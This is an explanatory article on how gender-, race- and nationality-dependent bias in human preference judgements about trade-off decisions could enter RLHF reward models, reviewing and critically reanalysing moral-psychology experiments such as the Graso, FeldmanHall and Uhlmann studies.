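# Identity-dependent bias in human preference labels for trade-off decisions

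## Preference labels, trade-off decisions and identity effects

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Some of these judgements concern decisions in which somebody loses out whatever happens. The gender, race or nationality of the people who lose out can influence how others judge such decisions, as can the size of the loss.

A workplace example shows where identity-dependent bias could enter training. A manager asks an AI system whether to adopt a staff programme that cuts reports of harassment, incivility, damaging gossip and discrimination by 36 per cent. Most employees would be better off, but a few would find the programme offensive and suffer psychologically. The system drafts one answer that recommends the programme and one that advises against it, and a human rater picks the better draft. The few who suffer are men in one version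 of the case and women in another, with every other word the same. The bias would appear as a different pick in the two versions.

The programme comes from an experiment on human judgement in *Worth the Risk?* (Graso, Reynolds and Aquino, 2023), which involved no AI system. Adopting the programme hurts a few people, and dropping it leaves everyone else with the harassment. A choice like this, in which every option harms some people or fails to help them, is a trade-off decision.

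### From a label to a trained model

The person who compares the drafts is a labeller (the literature also says annotator or rater). The record of the pick is a preference label, which shows little more than that one person judged one of two AI responses, or one of two outcomes, better than the other. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that preference datasets typically contain the prompt, the two responses and the pick, often with a time stamp and only sometimes with a code for the labeller, but not the labeller's reasons.

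Developers collect comparisons because judging responses is easier than writing them. Lambert adds, in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, that developers fall back on preferences when there is no correct answer to check against. A program can test whether code runs but not whether the workplace scheme is worth its cost, so human picks carry a lot of weight in trade-off decisions.

Developers usually turn picks into a finished system through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single numerical score. Last, they adjust the language model to produce responses with higher scores, while a penalty keeps it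 from drifting too far from its starting point. The result is called the trained policy, where a "policy" is whatever turns a prompt into a response. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) points out that when several labellers judge the same pair, developers also combine their answers before training the reward model, for instance by majority vote.

The link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one option:

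$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the two responses, $r_i$ and $r_j$ are their scores, $P(i \succ j)$ is the probability that a labeller prefers $i$ to $j$, and $e$ is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. If the draft recommending the programme scores one point more than the draft advising against it, the probability that a labeller prefers it is about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises this to about 88 per cent. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a score of 4 can't be interpreted without another score to compare it with.

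Training uses the formula in reverse, inferring scores from labellers' picks. For each label, the reward model's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the response the labeller chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen draft one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point below. Training adjusts the model to make the total penalty as small as possible. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the effect as moving the model's win probabilities until they match the win rates in the human data. If 70 labellers in 100 favour the recommending draft, the matching score gap is about 0.85. The calculation is the same whatever their reasons, so if their picks depended on who was harmed, the scores can come to depend on that too.

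A single score also combines many influences, among which Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the labeller's psychology and culture and the interface in which the labeller worked. A label on the workplace case may reflect a well-organised draft, sound advice, or more sympathy for one sex than the other, and the reward model receives the same pick each time.

Lambert now treats RLHF as one part of a longer process for refining language models, which also includes training on problems with checkable answers. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which Coyne describes as increasingly popular. It trains the language model directly on the preference data, so the labels shape the model's behaviour under either method.

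### Instrumental harm

Moral psychologists call the harm in the workplace case instrumental harm, meaning harm to some people that the judge finds acceptable because it brings about a greater good for others. The term comes from *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017, in print 2018), where Kahane, Everett and colleagues note that throwing someone in front of a train for fun is not instrumental harm because it serves no greater good.

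Kahane and colleagues divided utilitarianism into two parts to resolve a confusion in earlier research. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Psychologists had long studied it with trolley problems, in which killing one person saves several, and had counted every vote for the sacrifice as a utilitarian judgement. But people with psychopathic traits, who tend to show little concern for the general good, were more likely to vote for the sacrifice. Kahane and colleagues argued that utilitarianism involves both a willingness to harm some people for the sake of others and impartial beneficence, which is equal concern for everyone's well-being, with no extra weight for oneself, one's family or one's compatriots. Trolley problems measure the willingness to harm but very little of the impartial beneficence.

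Their Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures both. The team began with 94 candidate statements, kept 77 after consulting 11 moral philosophers, and asked 960 online participants to rate those. They then analysed which answers went together and cut the list to nine statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five concern impartial beneficence; one of them says it is just as wrong to fail to help someone as to harm them. Four concern instrumental harm, covering torture to find a bomb, temporary political oppression, harming one innocent person as a means of helping several, and the deaths of innocent people as "collateral damage". In a fresh sample of 282 people, the two halves correlated at only 0.14, so a person's willingness to accept harm for the greater good predicts very little about whether they count everyone equally. Among moral philosophers, the two were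 closely associated.

The four harm statements specify nothing about the victims except their innocence. This was partly deliberate, as Kahane and colleagues dropped a statement from an earlier draft that compared killing a severely mentally disabled human being with killing a healthy chimpanzee. It fitted the other statements least well and mixed instrumental harm with impartiality. The finished scale therefore cannot measure whether someone accepts harm to men more readily than harm to women. Someone who accepts every sacrifice may be as indifferent to the victim's identity as someone who refuses every sacrifice. Graso and colleagues kept the scale's general idea, rewrote the statements to fit a particular programme, and varied who the victims were.

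Applying the term "instrumental harm" to the workplace stretches it somewhat, because the offended employees' distress is a side effect of what reduces harassment and does not itself reduce it. Many philosophers think the difference between harming someone as a means and harming someone as a side effect matters. The Oxford scale covers both, since three of its harm statements describe harm as a means and the one about collateral damage describes a side effect. Below, "instrumental harm" has the same broad sense.

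### The identity effect

An identity attribute is a personal characteristic such as gender, race, nationality, age or social status. An identity swap is a second version of a case that changes only that attribute. In the workplace case, the swap must be made in the manager's question and both drafts, or the two versions would differ in more than gender.

The identity effect is the change in judgement that follows from the swap. For preference labels it is a difference between two probabilities:

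$$\Delta = P(R \succ C \mid \text{men harmed}) - P(R \succ C \mid \text{women harmed})$$

$R$ is the draft that recommends the programme, $C$ is the draft that cautions against it, and each $P$ is the probability that a labeller from a given pool prefers $R$. As an invented example, suppose 100 labellers, picked at random from the pool, see the version in which men suffer, and 62 choose $R$. Another 100 see the version in which women suffer, and 48 choose $R$. The estimated effect is 14 percentage points towards accepting harm to men more readily. Many of the real experiments collect ratings on a scale, and there the effect is the difference between two average ratings.

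$\Delta$ depends on both the pool and the case. It is also an average, so it can be zero in a pool where half the labellers favour men and the other half favour women by the same amount.

### Noise, labellers and signalled facts

Labellers misread, get tired and click the wrong button, and this random noise is the easiest thing to mistake for an identity effect. With 100 labellers on each version, chance alone gives the difference a standard error of about 7 points, so the 14-point difference in the example is only just distinguishable from luck. With 1,000 on each, the standard error falls to about 2. Collecting more labels shrinks noise that is independent from one labeller to the next, but not a tilt that persists in one direction, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk emphasise. Their paper is about labellers under sustained stress and offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, with no experiment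 yet, but the point is arithmetic and holds for a tilt with any cause.

Random errors also tend to hide an identity effect. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels flips at random, both probabilities move towards one half and the measured effect becomes $(1 - 2\varepsilon)\Delta$. With one label in ten flipped, a true gap of 14 points is measured as about 11. Reward models tolerate a good deal of this noise. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a public set of preference labels. The average score gap between the two responses halved when about 16 per cent of labels were swapped for a small model and about 33 per cent for a larger one. As the noise grew, though, the scores followed the length of the responses more closely.

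Labels can be noisy even when labellers make no slips. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that labellers often have no settled opinion on the question in front of them and form one on the spot from whatever stands out. In PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found that about a fifth of pairs of closely similar prompts had scores at least 15 points apart. In the workplace case, the victims' gender may be one of the things that stand out, so a labeller with no fixed view of such programmes could still show a fairly stable identity effect.

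Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research showing that labellers' beliefs and identities influence which messages they mark as toxic. This variation between people judging the same text is distinct from an identity effect, in which the same sort of people judge two texts differently. Either can occur alone, but they can also combine. In the workplace experiment, women accepted the programme more readily when it harmed men, while men showed no such gap. If that pattern is general, an all-female pool of labellers would produce a large identity effect on this case and an all-male pool almost none. Pooling everyone's labels gives a mixture of the two, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes more generally that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference". The result depends on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the answers.

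The effect of identity itself is hardest to separate from the effect of a fact that identity signals. Suppose labellers choose between a man and a woman for a scarce osteoporosis drug, and they favour the woman. Older women break bones more often than older men, so the labellers may care only about medical need and use gender as a clue to it. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) analysed this problem in political surveys in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. When a survey describes a country as "a democracy", respondents also change their beliefs about where the country is, and any difference in their answers may come from the location. The same happens with race and gender. Two versions of a scenario are information equivalent only if swapping one for the other leaves respondents' other beliefs unchanged. Researchers showed any awareness of the problem in only 14 per cent of the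 scenario-based experiments that the paper reviewed.

So the "everything else" in an identity swap has to include what labellers infer as well as what they read. One remedy is to state the fact outright, for example by giving both patients the same fracture risk, but Dafoe and colleagues found that this controls only the stated fact and others closely tied to it. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract did not help. Graso and colleagues checked one inference by asking participants how badly the programme affected the people it harmed, and the answers were about the same whether those people were men or women. They could not rule out other inferences. They acknowledge that a story about a toxic office may bring sexual harassment to mind without mentioning it, and a participant who thinks of women as its usual targets may be weighing that history.

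### Effect and bias

An identity effect is a measurement, but calling it a bias is a judgement that requires a standard. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. *Bias*, a review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains the definition with a coin and a referee. Calling a coin biased means only that it departs from what a fair coin would do, while calling a referee biased is a criticism, because the referee departs from a norm of impartiality. Identity-dependent bias is therefore an identity effect that violates a stated standard for judging such cases.

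The standard for judging a preference label depends partly on the labellers' role, which developers seldom specify. Coyne distinguishes three possibilities. Labellers may be standing in for the designers, in which case a label is wrong whenever the designers would have picked the other draft. They may be providing evidence about some fact, such as whether an answer is harmful or what the community thinks, in which case a label can be wrong about that fact. Or they may have authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public, which gives developers a reason to follow their decision even when the developers disagree. A 14-point gap on the workplace programme would clearly be a mistake if the labellers' job is to apply a company policy of counting harm to men and women equally, but it could be an accurate answer if their job is to report what the public thinks.

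## Experiments on the gender of the person harmed

The workplace programme study was the first of three in which Graso and colleagues tested whether people accept a useful but harmful programme more readily when it harms men than when it harms women. In all three they did, by between a quarter and a little over half of a point on a seven-point scale. The participants were Americans paid to take online surveys. Each saw only one version of any given story, so nobody rated harm to men and harm to women side by side.

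### Programmes that hurt one sex

For the workplace study, the researchers recruited 200 people and kept the 160 who missed at most one of six reading and attention checks. Participants rated six statements from 1 to 7, including one that the programme was worth adopting despite its drawbacks, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Acceptance averaged 4.51 when men suffered and 3.94 when women did. The 0.57-point gap is 0.39 standard deviations, or about 0.39 times the typical distance between one person's rating and the average. The two groups' ratings overlapped a great deal, so many people who read about harm to women liked the programme better than many who read about harm to men. The estimate is also imprecise, as the data are compatible with a true gap anywhere from 0.11 to 1.01 points.

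Graso and colleagues argue that participants did not simply think the programme hurt women more, because agreement that it had "a negative effect" was nearly identical in the two versions. However, the margin of error for this comparison is about half a point in either direction, almost as large as the gap in acceptance, so it can rule out a large difference in perceived harm but not a moderate one. Participants also rated whether they agreed that the effect was negative, which is a little different from rating how bad it was.

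The first study used a single story about one office, so the second used five stories to test whether the result held more generally. In one, a painkiller cuts chronic pain by 40 per cent for one sex and raises it by 10 per cent for the other. In another, a teaching method raises girls' grades and lowers boys', or the reverse. The others concern a weight-loss shake, an advertisement that encourages some poor people to look for job training but leaves others more hopeless, and a cream that protects one sex against sexual infections but numbs the other. The researchers randomly chose which sex would lose in each story, so the same participant might read about men losing in one and women losing in the next. Among 233 people, support was 0.36 points higher when women gained and men lost.

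When these stories move the harm from men to women, they also move the benefit from women to men. So someone who hates to see women harmed and someone who is keen to see women helped will give the same answers, and Graso and colleagues concede that their first two studies cannot tell these people apart. This is less of a problem in the office story, where the programme helps "most employees", though readers may well assume that the sex that was not offended gained the most.

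The third study largely removes this problem, because the carers are harmed and the benefit always goes to the babies, small children, patients or nursing-home residents they look after. Mothers or fathers sleep worse because of a programme that settles their baby, and nurses get headaches from protective equipment that makes it easier to talk to patients. Graso and colleagues chose caregiving because women are traditionally expected to make most of the sacrifices there, and they predicted that the gap would disappear. Among 225 people it was 0.25 points, which is smaller than before but still very unlikely to be due to chance. The stories differ too much for a strict comparison between the studies, but 0.25 is probably the fairest estimate of how much more people mind harm to women, separate from how much they want women to benefit.

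Even this estimate may be confounded by the number of people harmed. Most nurses and nursery workers are women, and the stories, as Graso and colleagues summarise them, do not give the number of staff who suffered. A participant who pictures two male nurses on a ward of thirty could sensibly conclude that a harm confined to the men affects fewer people. The preference would then come from a belief about numbers rather than from sympathy. Of the five stories, only the one about mothers and fathers clearly avoids this problem.

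### The judge's own gender and politics

For each study, the table shows how many points higher acceptance was when men were harmed than when women were.

| Study by Graso and colleagues | All participants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace programme | 0.57 | 1.54 | 0.13 (within chance) |
| Five programmes that help one sex and hurt the other | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.14 (within chance) |
| Five caregiving programmes | 0.25 | no reliable difference from men | no reliable difference from women |

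In the first two studies, most of the gap came from women. In the first study's workplace scenario, women on average leaned towards the programme when it hurt men (4.64) and against it when it hurt women (3.10). But two-thirds of that sample were men, which leaves only about 25 women for each version, and the researchers had not preregistered this comparison. The second study found the same pattern in a weaker form with a balanced sample, which makes it more believable. These results don't establish that men are neutral, because the uncertainty around their estimated gap of 0.14 allows a true gap of about 0.4.

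The overall gap also depends on the mix of participants. If the workplace sample had been half men and half women, and each group had answered as it did, the gap would have been about 0.8 instead of 0.57.

In the caregiving study, both men and women showed the gap. Graso and colleagues suggest this may mean that women in the earlier studies were avoiding harm to women more than seeking benefits for them, since a gap remained when no woman stood to benefit as a woman. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't explain why men in the third study also showed the gap.

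In the second study, the gap was wider among people who favoured social and economic equality in general and among those who called themselves feminists. Tania Reynolds, one of the researchers, suggested in PsyPost's *New psychology research shows people are more willing to harm men* that such people may think men have benefited throughout history, and so consider it fair if men now lose something and women gain. The third study fits this less well, because feminist views made no difference there. Liberals were slightly more willing than conservatives to accept programmes that hurt men, and equally willing to accept programmes that hurt women, but the effect of politics on the gap fell just short of statistical significance. Graso and colleagues list liberal views, along with feminist and egalitarian ones, as a source of larger gaps, but the evidence that liberal views widen the gap is weak.

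These political comparisons were all exploratory. They also overlap with the comparison between men and women, because women are on average more sympathetic to feminism. The researchers tested gender, feminism and egalitarianism in separate models, so the three results may partly reflect a single effect.

### The footbridge

Graso and colleagues built on research about much graver harms. In *Moral Chivalry*, FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues (2016) used the footbridge version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pushes a bystander off a bridge into its path. They asked 50 Americans whether they would push a man or a woman, and 44 (88 per cent) chose the man. Male and female participants answered alike. One participant explained afterwards that "women are fragile".

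Researchers often cite the 88 per cent figure, but it is easy to misread. The question assumed that someone would be pushed and let participants choose only who, so the figure does not show that 88 per cent of people approve of pushing a man. Participants also saw both people together and could not call them equal, so someone with a slight preference gave the same answer as someone with a firm conviction.

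FeldmanHall and colleagues then asked 152 people to rate their willingness to push on a ten-point scale, with each person reading about only one of a man, a woman or a "person" on the bridge. The averages were 3.3 for the man, 3.0 for the woman and 4.3 for the person of unspecified gender. They conclude that participants were less willing to push a woman than a man. However, their statistical test compares all three averages at once, so a positive result means only that at least one average differs from the others.

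A rough calculation shows that the significant result comes mainly from the bystander without a gender, whom people were more willing to push than either the man or the woman. Answers in both the man and the woman groups had a standard deviation of 2.4. If each group had about 50 people, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.48 points. Chance alone would then produce a gap at least as large as the 0.3 points between the man and the woman about half the time. The gap between the unspecified person and the woman is 1.3 points, more than twice its standard error. Perhaps any detail makes a victim easier to picture and harder to push, but that is a guess.

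These ratings therefore give no reliable evidence that people would rather push a man, but they don't rule it out either. If the true gap were 0.3 points, a study would need about 1,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. The two experiments support the conclusion that most people pick the man when they must pick somebody, and that any difference in how acceptable they find each push, when judged on its own, is too small to detect in a study of this size.

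### Paying to stop a shock

FeldmanHall and colleagues also ran an experiment with real money, on 57 adults in Britain. Each participant received £20 and made 20 decisions with £1 at stake in each. Each time, they could give up some or all of the pound to weaken an electric shock to another person, whom they watched on video. The researchers would multiply the money participants kept by up to ten, so someone who paid nothing could take home up to £200.

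Participants who watched a man kept £12.54 on average, and those who watched a woman kept £8.76, a gap of 0.82 standard deviations. Those who watched a woman spent about 50% more to spare her. An online version of the task gave the same result. The decider's gender did not reliably change the size of the gap, whereas it did in the first two studies by Graso and colleagues.

This is the largest gap in any of the experiments with separate groups, and the one with actual consequences for the participants. But the videos showed only one man and one woman, so every other difference between those two people is mixed up with the difference in gender. The researchers matched the videos for visible pain, and participants rated the two people as about equally likeable and familiar. A separate group found the man more attractive and more approachable, which should have led participants to help him more.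 Even with this matching, one man and one woman can't represent men and women in general. The task also differs from instrumental harm because it involves no greater good. Participants weighed another person's pain against their own money, and a reluctance to profit from hurting a woman may not carry over to judgements about policy.

### Other samples and other tasks

Graso and Reynolds (2024), in *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm*, a review in *Biology Letters*, gathered the evidence that people take harm to women more seriously than identical harm to men. They describe no independent replication of the three 2023 studies and acknowledge that the experiments used mainly Western samples. They cite the footbridge result as support without separating the choice from the ratings. Beyond the original experiments, the evidence consists of scattered studies on related questions.

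The experiment closest in form is *Forced-choice decision-making in modified trolley dilemma situations* (Skulmowski, Bunge and colleagues, 2014). In virtual reality, 66 students in Germany controlled a trolley heading for a stationary train. A man stood on one side track and a woman on the other, and the student had two and a half seconds to steer left or right. Over ten such rounds, students hit the man 58 per cent of the time. That differs reliably from an even split but is far below the 88 per cent who chose the man on the footbridge, though both tasks forced a choice. Repetition may be one reason, since someone who faces the same decision ten times can even out their choices, as the researchers had expected. For comparison, when the students could save ten people by hitting one, they did so 96 per cent of the time.

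Students hit men and women about equally often during the first five rounds, and began to hit men more often only from the sixth. If protecting women were a reflex, the tilt should have appeared at the start, before students had time to think. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring the tendency to give socially approved answers also hit men more often, though the correlation was only 0.25. Both observations suggest that people apply a norm once they notice what the choice is about, but the evidence is weak, and the formal test found no change over the ten rounds. Male students had a larger tilt towards hitting men than female students (62 per cent against 55), the reverse of the pattern in the first two studies by Graso and colleagues, but this difference could also be due to chance.

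Navarick and Moreno (2022) found a much weaker effect in *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals*. They asked 431 students at a Californian university to imagine an emergency department after a mass shooting, with resources to treat only one of two dying patients at once. When the patients were a teenage boy and a teenage girl, both strangers, participants rated from 0 to 5 how likely they were to choose each one and how likely they were to flip a coin. The girl scored 3.38 and the boy 3.21, a statistically reliable but very small gap. When the patients differed in age instead, an eight-year-old girl scored 4.16 and an 80-year-old woman 2.52.

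About 68 per cent of the students gave the boy and the girl identical ratings, both for how likely they were to choose each and for how much each deserved care, so the average gap came from a minority. Three-quarters of the students were women, so the strong tilt among women in the workplace study evidently does not extend to every kind of case. The ratings of how much each patient deserved care showed no significant gap, but they should be given little weight. The spread that the article reports for the girl's scores is wider than a scale from 0 to 5 allows, which points to a misprint or an entry outside the range.

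*Saving Women First?* provides evidence from outside the United States and Europe about a real decision. It surveyed a representative sample of Jewish Israeli adults after Hamas released most of the women and children among its Israeli hostages in November 2023. Of those surveyed, 77 per cent favoured releasing women before men, with only modest differences between male and female respondents. However, the survey did not isolate the effect of gender, because respondents may have thought that women in captivity faced a higher risk of rape or of pregnancy. The paper raises this possibility but does not test it.

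Evidence from Asia concerns reactions to reported sex differences rather than to harm. Stewart-Williams, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *People react more positively to female- than to male-favoring sex differences*, had 303 people, nearly all American or British, read invented reports that one sex draws better or lies more often. Participants of both sexes reacted less positively to findings that favored men, by 0.58 standard deviations, and found them more harmful and upsetting. This replicated the researchers' earlier result, which they had also found in a Southeast Asian sample. The pattern may bear on trade-offs, but disliking an unflattering claim about women doesn't show that people would accept harm to men for the benefit of others.

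### Explanations

FeldmanHall and colleagues favour the explanation that people follow a social norm that women deserve protection. In follow-up surveys with 352 people, participants said that society regards harming a woman for money as less acceptable and less fair than harming a man. When asked who should leave a sinking ship first, all but one said either that women should or that there should be no order. Participants found reading about harm to a woman no more distressing than reading about harm to a man, so the difference seems to come from what people think is permissible rather than how upset they feel. However, the surveys asked new participants about society's rules, so they show that the norm exists but not that it influenced the people who paid to stop the shocks.

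Later work ties the norm to benevolent sexism, the belief that women are purer than men and need men to protect them. In the Israeli survey, people who held this belief were more likely to want women released first, while people who resented women as manipulative were more likely to object. *The psychological reason news reports single out women and children* (Petrova, 2026) describes six experiments in which Crean, Lourenco and Tasimi had more than 3,000 Americans read news stories about a bombing in Syria and rate their moral outrage. Female civilians provoked more outrage than male civilians, whether the story called them mothers or students, but female soldiers provoked no more than male soldiers. Benevolent sexism predicted greater outrage for civilian women but not for soldiers. Protection seems to depend on the woman fitting a role, so swapping "man" for "woman" may have quite different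 effects in different cases. However, these experiments measured anger at a bomber, not which harms people would accept in a trade-off.

Another set of explanations starts from stereotypes of victims and perpetrators. According to moral typecasting theory, people who witness harm sort those involved into perpetrators and victims, and struggle to see one person as both. If people more easily see men as perpetrators, men's suffering is harder to notice. Graso and Reynolds cite experiments in which participants read about harm to a victim of unspecified sex and more often remembered the victim as female. In another experiment, people watched animated triangles interact, and the more they saw a triangle as the victim, the more likely they were to call it female. People also assumed that women who lost their jobs felt more pain than men who did. Women's reputation for virtue may add to this. In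 *Moral Goodness is Gendered*, 270 people repeatedly compared two blurred versions of the same face. One group chose the version that looked more morally good, and another chose the one that looked more morally bad. When the researchers averaged the choices, 99 per cent of new participants thought the "good" face was a woman's. The same project found that a misdeed damaged people's opinion of a woman more than their opinion of a man, so the advantage is again conditional.

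The stereotype account predicts that people accept harm to men because they think men suffer less from it. FeldmanHall and colleagues found that participants did credit men with a higher tolerance for pain. This was by far the largest gap in their comparison of views about men and women, at 0.98 standard deviations. Someone who believes this may give equal weight to men's and women's suffering but expect men to suffer less from the same harm. Two results suggest that this belief is not the full explanation. Participants in the workplace study rated the negative effects on men and women about equally, though this estimate is imprecise, and the shock videos showed the man and the woman in similar visible pain.

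Some researchers offer an evolutionary explanation for the preference for saving women. A group that loses half its men can have as many children as before, while a group that loses half its women cannot, so groups that protected women may have grown faster and passed on the habit. Graso and Reynolds cite a 1994 study by Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama in which the preference disappeared once the people in danger were past middle age. Navarick and Moreno note that the differences in that study were small, at most 0.3 on a three-point scale. Shemanski's *Sacrificing men to save women* (2015) reported that men were more likely to save one person over a larger number when that person had more reproductive value to them.

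If biological differences between the sexes shaped individual judgement directly, men should show the gap at least as strongly as women, but they did not in the first two studies by Graso and colleagues. Putting a woman in uniform also removed the extra outrage, although a uniform does not change her capacity to have children. Stewart-Williams and colleagues avoid both objections by arguing that the biological differences act mainly through culture, which turns them into norms that vary from place to place. That version is more plausible, but it is hard to distinguish from the simpler claim that people follow a norm of protecting women in an experiment on present-day judgements.

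Norms of protection also do not fit easily with the feminist and egalitarian pattern in the second study by Graso and colleagues. A believer in benevolent sexism may spare women because they see them as delicate, while a feminist may spare them because they think women have borne enough already. Despite their different views on gender, the two may well give the same rating, and so the same preference label, to a programme that hurts men to help women. Changing the story, for example by putting the woman in uniform or making children the beneficiaries, might change one person's rating but not the other's.

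## Experiments on the race and nationality of the person harmed

In the gender experiments, it was unclear whether participants' politics were related to how much more they minded harm to women. Politics matters more when the victims differ in race or nationality. Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, found that American liberals were more willing to accept the sacrifice of a White man than of a Black man, and that conservatives were more willing to accept the deaths of Iraqi civilians than of Americans. Yet few people on either side thought that race or nationality should count.

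To check this last point before running the experiments, the researchers asked 238 students at the University of California, Irvine, which facts about a victim should influence a decision to harm someone for a greater good. For both race and nationality, 87 per cent said the fact was irrelevant, close to the 92 per cent for the victim's birthday. Eighty per cent said gender was irrelevant, but only 38 per cent said the same of age, and the students split almost evenly over health. Their politics did not reliably affect any of these answers.

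### Chip Ellsworth III and Tyrone Payton

In the first experiment, 88 Irvine students read a variant of the footbridge story in which someone throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. In one version, the man is Chip Ellsworth III and the people in the bus belong to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. In the other, he is Tyrone Payton and they belong to the New York Philharmonic. Only the names suggest the characters' race.

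Participants rated how justified and how moral the act was, and how far they agreed with three general statements, such as that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save a larger number. The researchers combined the five answers into one score. Participants with high scores leaned towards consequentialism, the view that results decide whether an act is right, while those with low scores leaned towards deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm.

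Liberals scored higher when Chip died than when Tyrone did, while more conservative participants scored about the same for both. The sample leaned left, and the researchers compared someone one standard deviation to the left of its average with someone one standard deviation to the right, so the "more conservative" participants may have been close to moderate.

The swap also changed who was in the bus, so a liberal keen to save Black musicians would give the same answer as one unwilling to see a Black man thrown to his death. Graso and colleagues had the same problem with programmes that help one sex and hurt the other. Uhlmann and colleagues avoided it with a second story, in which someone throws a badly injured man off an overcrowded lifeboat to stop it sinking. Only the man's name differs between versions, and he would have died anyway.

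The 176 participants were Cornell students and adults the researchers approached in a public place in southern California. Liberals again accepted Chip's death more readily, though the gap was about half as large, and the more conservative participants again showed no reliable difference. The sample as a whole showed no reliable gap either, so an analysis that ignored politics would have missed the one among liberals.

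The researchers asked the Californian adults to guess the victim's race. Of those who read about Chip, 79 per cent thought he was White, and 64 per cent of those who read about Tyrone thought he was Black. So about a third of the Tyrone readers did not infer the intended race, which probably weakened the effect. The pattern held when the researchers analysed only the people who had guessed the intended race.

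The names may also suggest more than race. "Chip Ellsworth III" sounds like a man with inherited money, and some liberals may have felt less sympathy for him for that reason. The two versions would then not be information equivalent. The researchers did not ask participants how rich they imagined either man to be.

When the researchers asked the same adults whether they would have answered differently if the victim had been of another race, 92 per cent said no. Liberals said no about as often as conservatives, although the gap came from liberals' ratings. If the gap is real, some of the people who said no were mistaken about themselves, but there is no way to tell which ones because each person saw only one version. Asking labellers whether a victim's identity swayed them is therefore a poor way to find out.

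### One person, both versions

Liberals may believe that a Black man's life should count for more, for instance because of past injustice, and so see nothing wrong with giving different answers for the two men. To test this, Uhlmann and colleagues showed 38 students both versions of the trolley story on separate pages and told them not to turn back. Some students read about Tyrone first and others about Chip. Anyone who thought race should count could rate the two sacrifices differently.

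The students' answers barely differed between the two versions. Twenty-four of the 38 gave exactly the same answers to both, and the correlation between the first and second scores was 0.98. Every student also wrote that race should not be considered in such a decision, and one added that "race is unimportant in these matters unless you are a racist".

The level of the scores nevertheless depended on which version a student saw first. The table gives average scores in standard deviations above or below the sample average, so a negative number means more opposition to the sacrifice than average.

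| Group and order | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, Tyrone first | −0.45 (Tyrone) | −0.51 (Chip) |
| Liberals, Chip first | 0.19 (Chip) | 0.19 (Tyrone) |
| Conservatives, Tyrone first | 0.50 (Tyrone) | 0.26 (Chip) |
| Conservatives, Chip first | −0.18 (Chip) | −0.10 (Tyrone) |

Liberals who began with Tyrone opposed his sacrifice and then Chip's as well. Liberals who began with Chip were more accepting of his sacrifice and then of Tyrone's. The first answers alone show a gap of 0.64 standard deviations between the two victims. Averaging all the liberals' answers, with equal weight for each order, gives −0.13 for Tyrone and −0.16 for Chip, which is almost no gap.

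Uhlmann and colleagues write that seeing both versions eliminated the liberals' bias, but it would be more accurate to say that students carried the bias over from the first version to the second. If developers gave each labeller both versions of a case, one after the other, they could see perfectly matched answers and wrongly conclude that identity had no effect, even though the first version had determined both answers. The order alone is enough to mislead here, though separate and joint judgement also differ in more general ways.

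The 0.98 correlation probably overstates how principled the students were. Half of the questions were general statements about sacrificing innocent people, worded identically on both pages, and students could easily remember their answers from a minute earlier. Some may also have noticed the names and wanted to avoid looking prejudiced.

The statistics also contain a mistake. The researchers report a significant combined effect of order and politics, $F(1, 68) = 4.82$, $p = .032$. The 68 degrees of freedom are roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the noise, and 38 people can't supply that many. The number evidently comes from counting 76 answers, two per person, and subtracting the eight quantities the model estimates. This treats each student's two answers as if they came from different students, when the second answer was almost a copy of the first.

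With one combined score per student and four estimated quantities, 34 degrees of freedom remain. The reported figures allow a rough correction:

$$F \approx 4.82 \times \frac{34}{68 \times 0.99} \approx 2.4$$

The 0.99 is approximately the share of the variation that lies between students, as the correlation of 0.98 implies. The order effect has an F of 2.4 on 1 and 34 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about .13, so chance could easily have produced it. The students' consistency is well supported by their raw answers. The evidence that the first version set the level for both is weak by itself, though it fits the earlier trolley experiment.

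### Civilians killed in war

The next experiment used a subject that conservatives were likely to feel strongly about. Early in the Iraq war, 144 students at two Californian universities read about a military attack whose planners foresaw, but did not intend, the deaths of innocent civilians. In one version, American troops attack Iraqi insurgents and Iraqi civilians die. In the other, Iraqi insurgents attack American troops and American civilians die. In both, the leaders reason that the attack will save more lives later.

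Uhlmann and colleagues report these results as regression slopes. The table converts them roughly into standard deviations, for people one standard deviation to the left or right of each sample's political average.

| Experiment | More liberal participants | More conservative participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley | 1.0 towards accepting Chip's death | none |
| Lifeboat | 0.5 towards accepting Chip's death | 0.1 towards accepting Tyrone's (within chance) |
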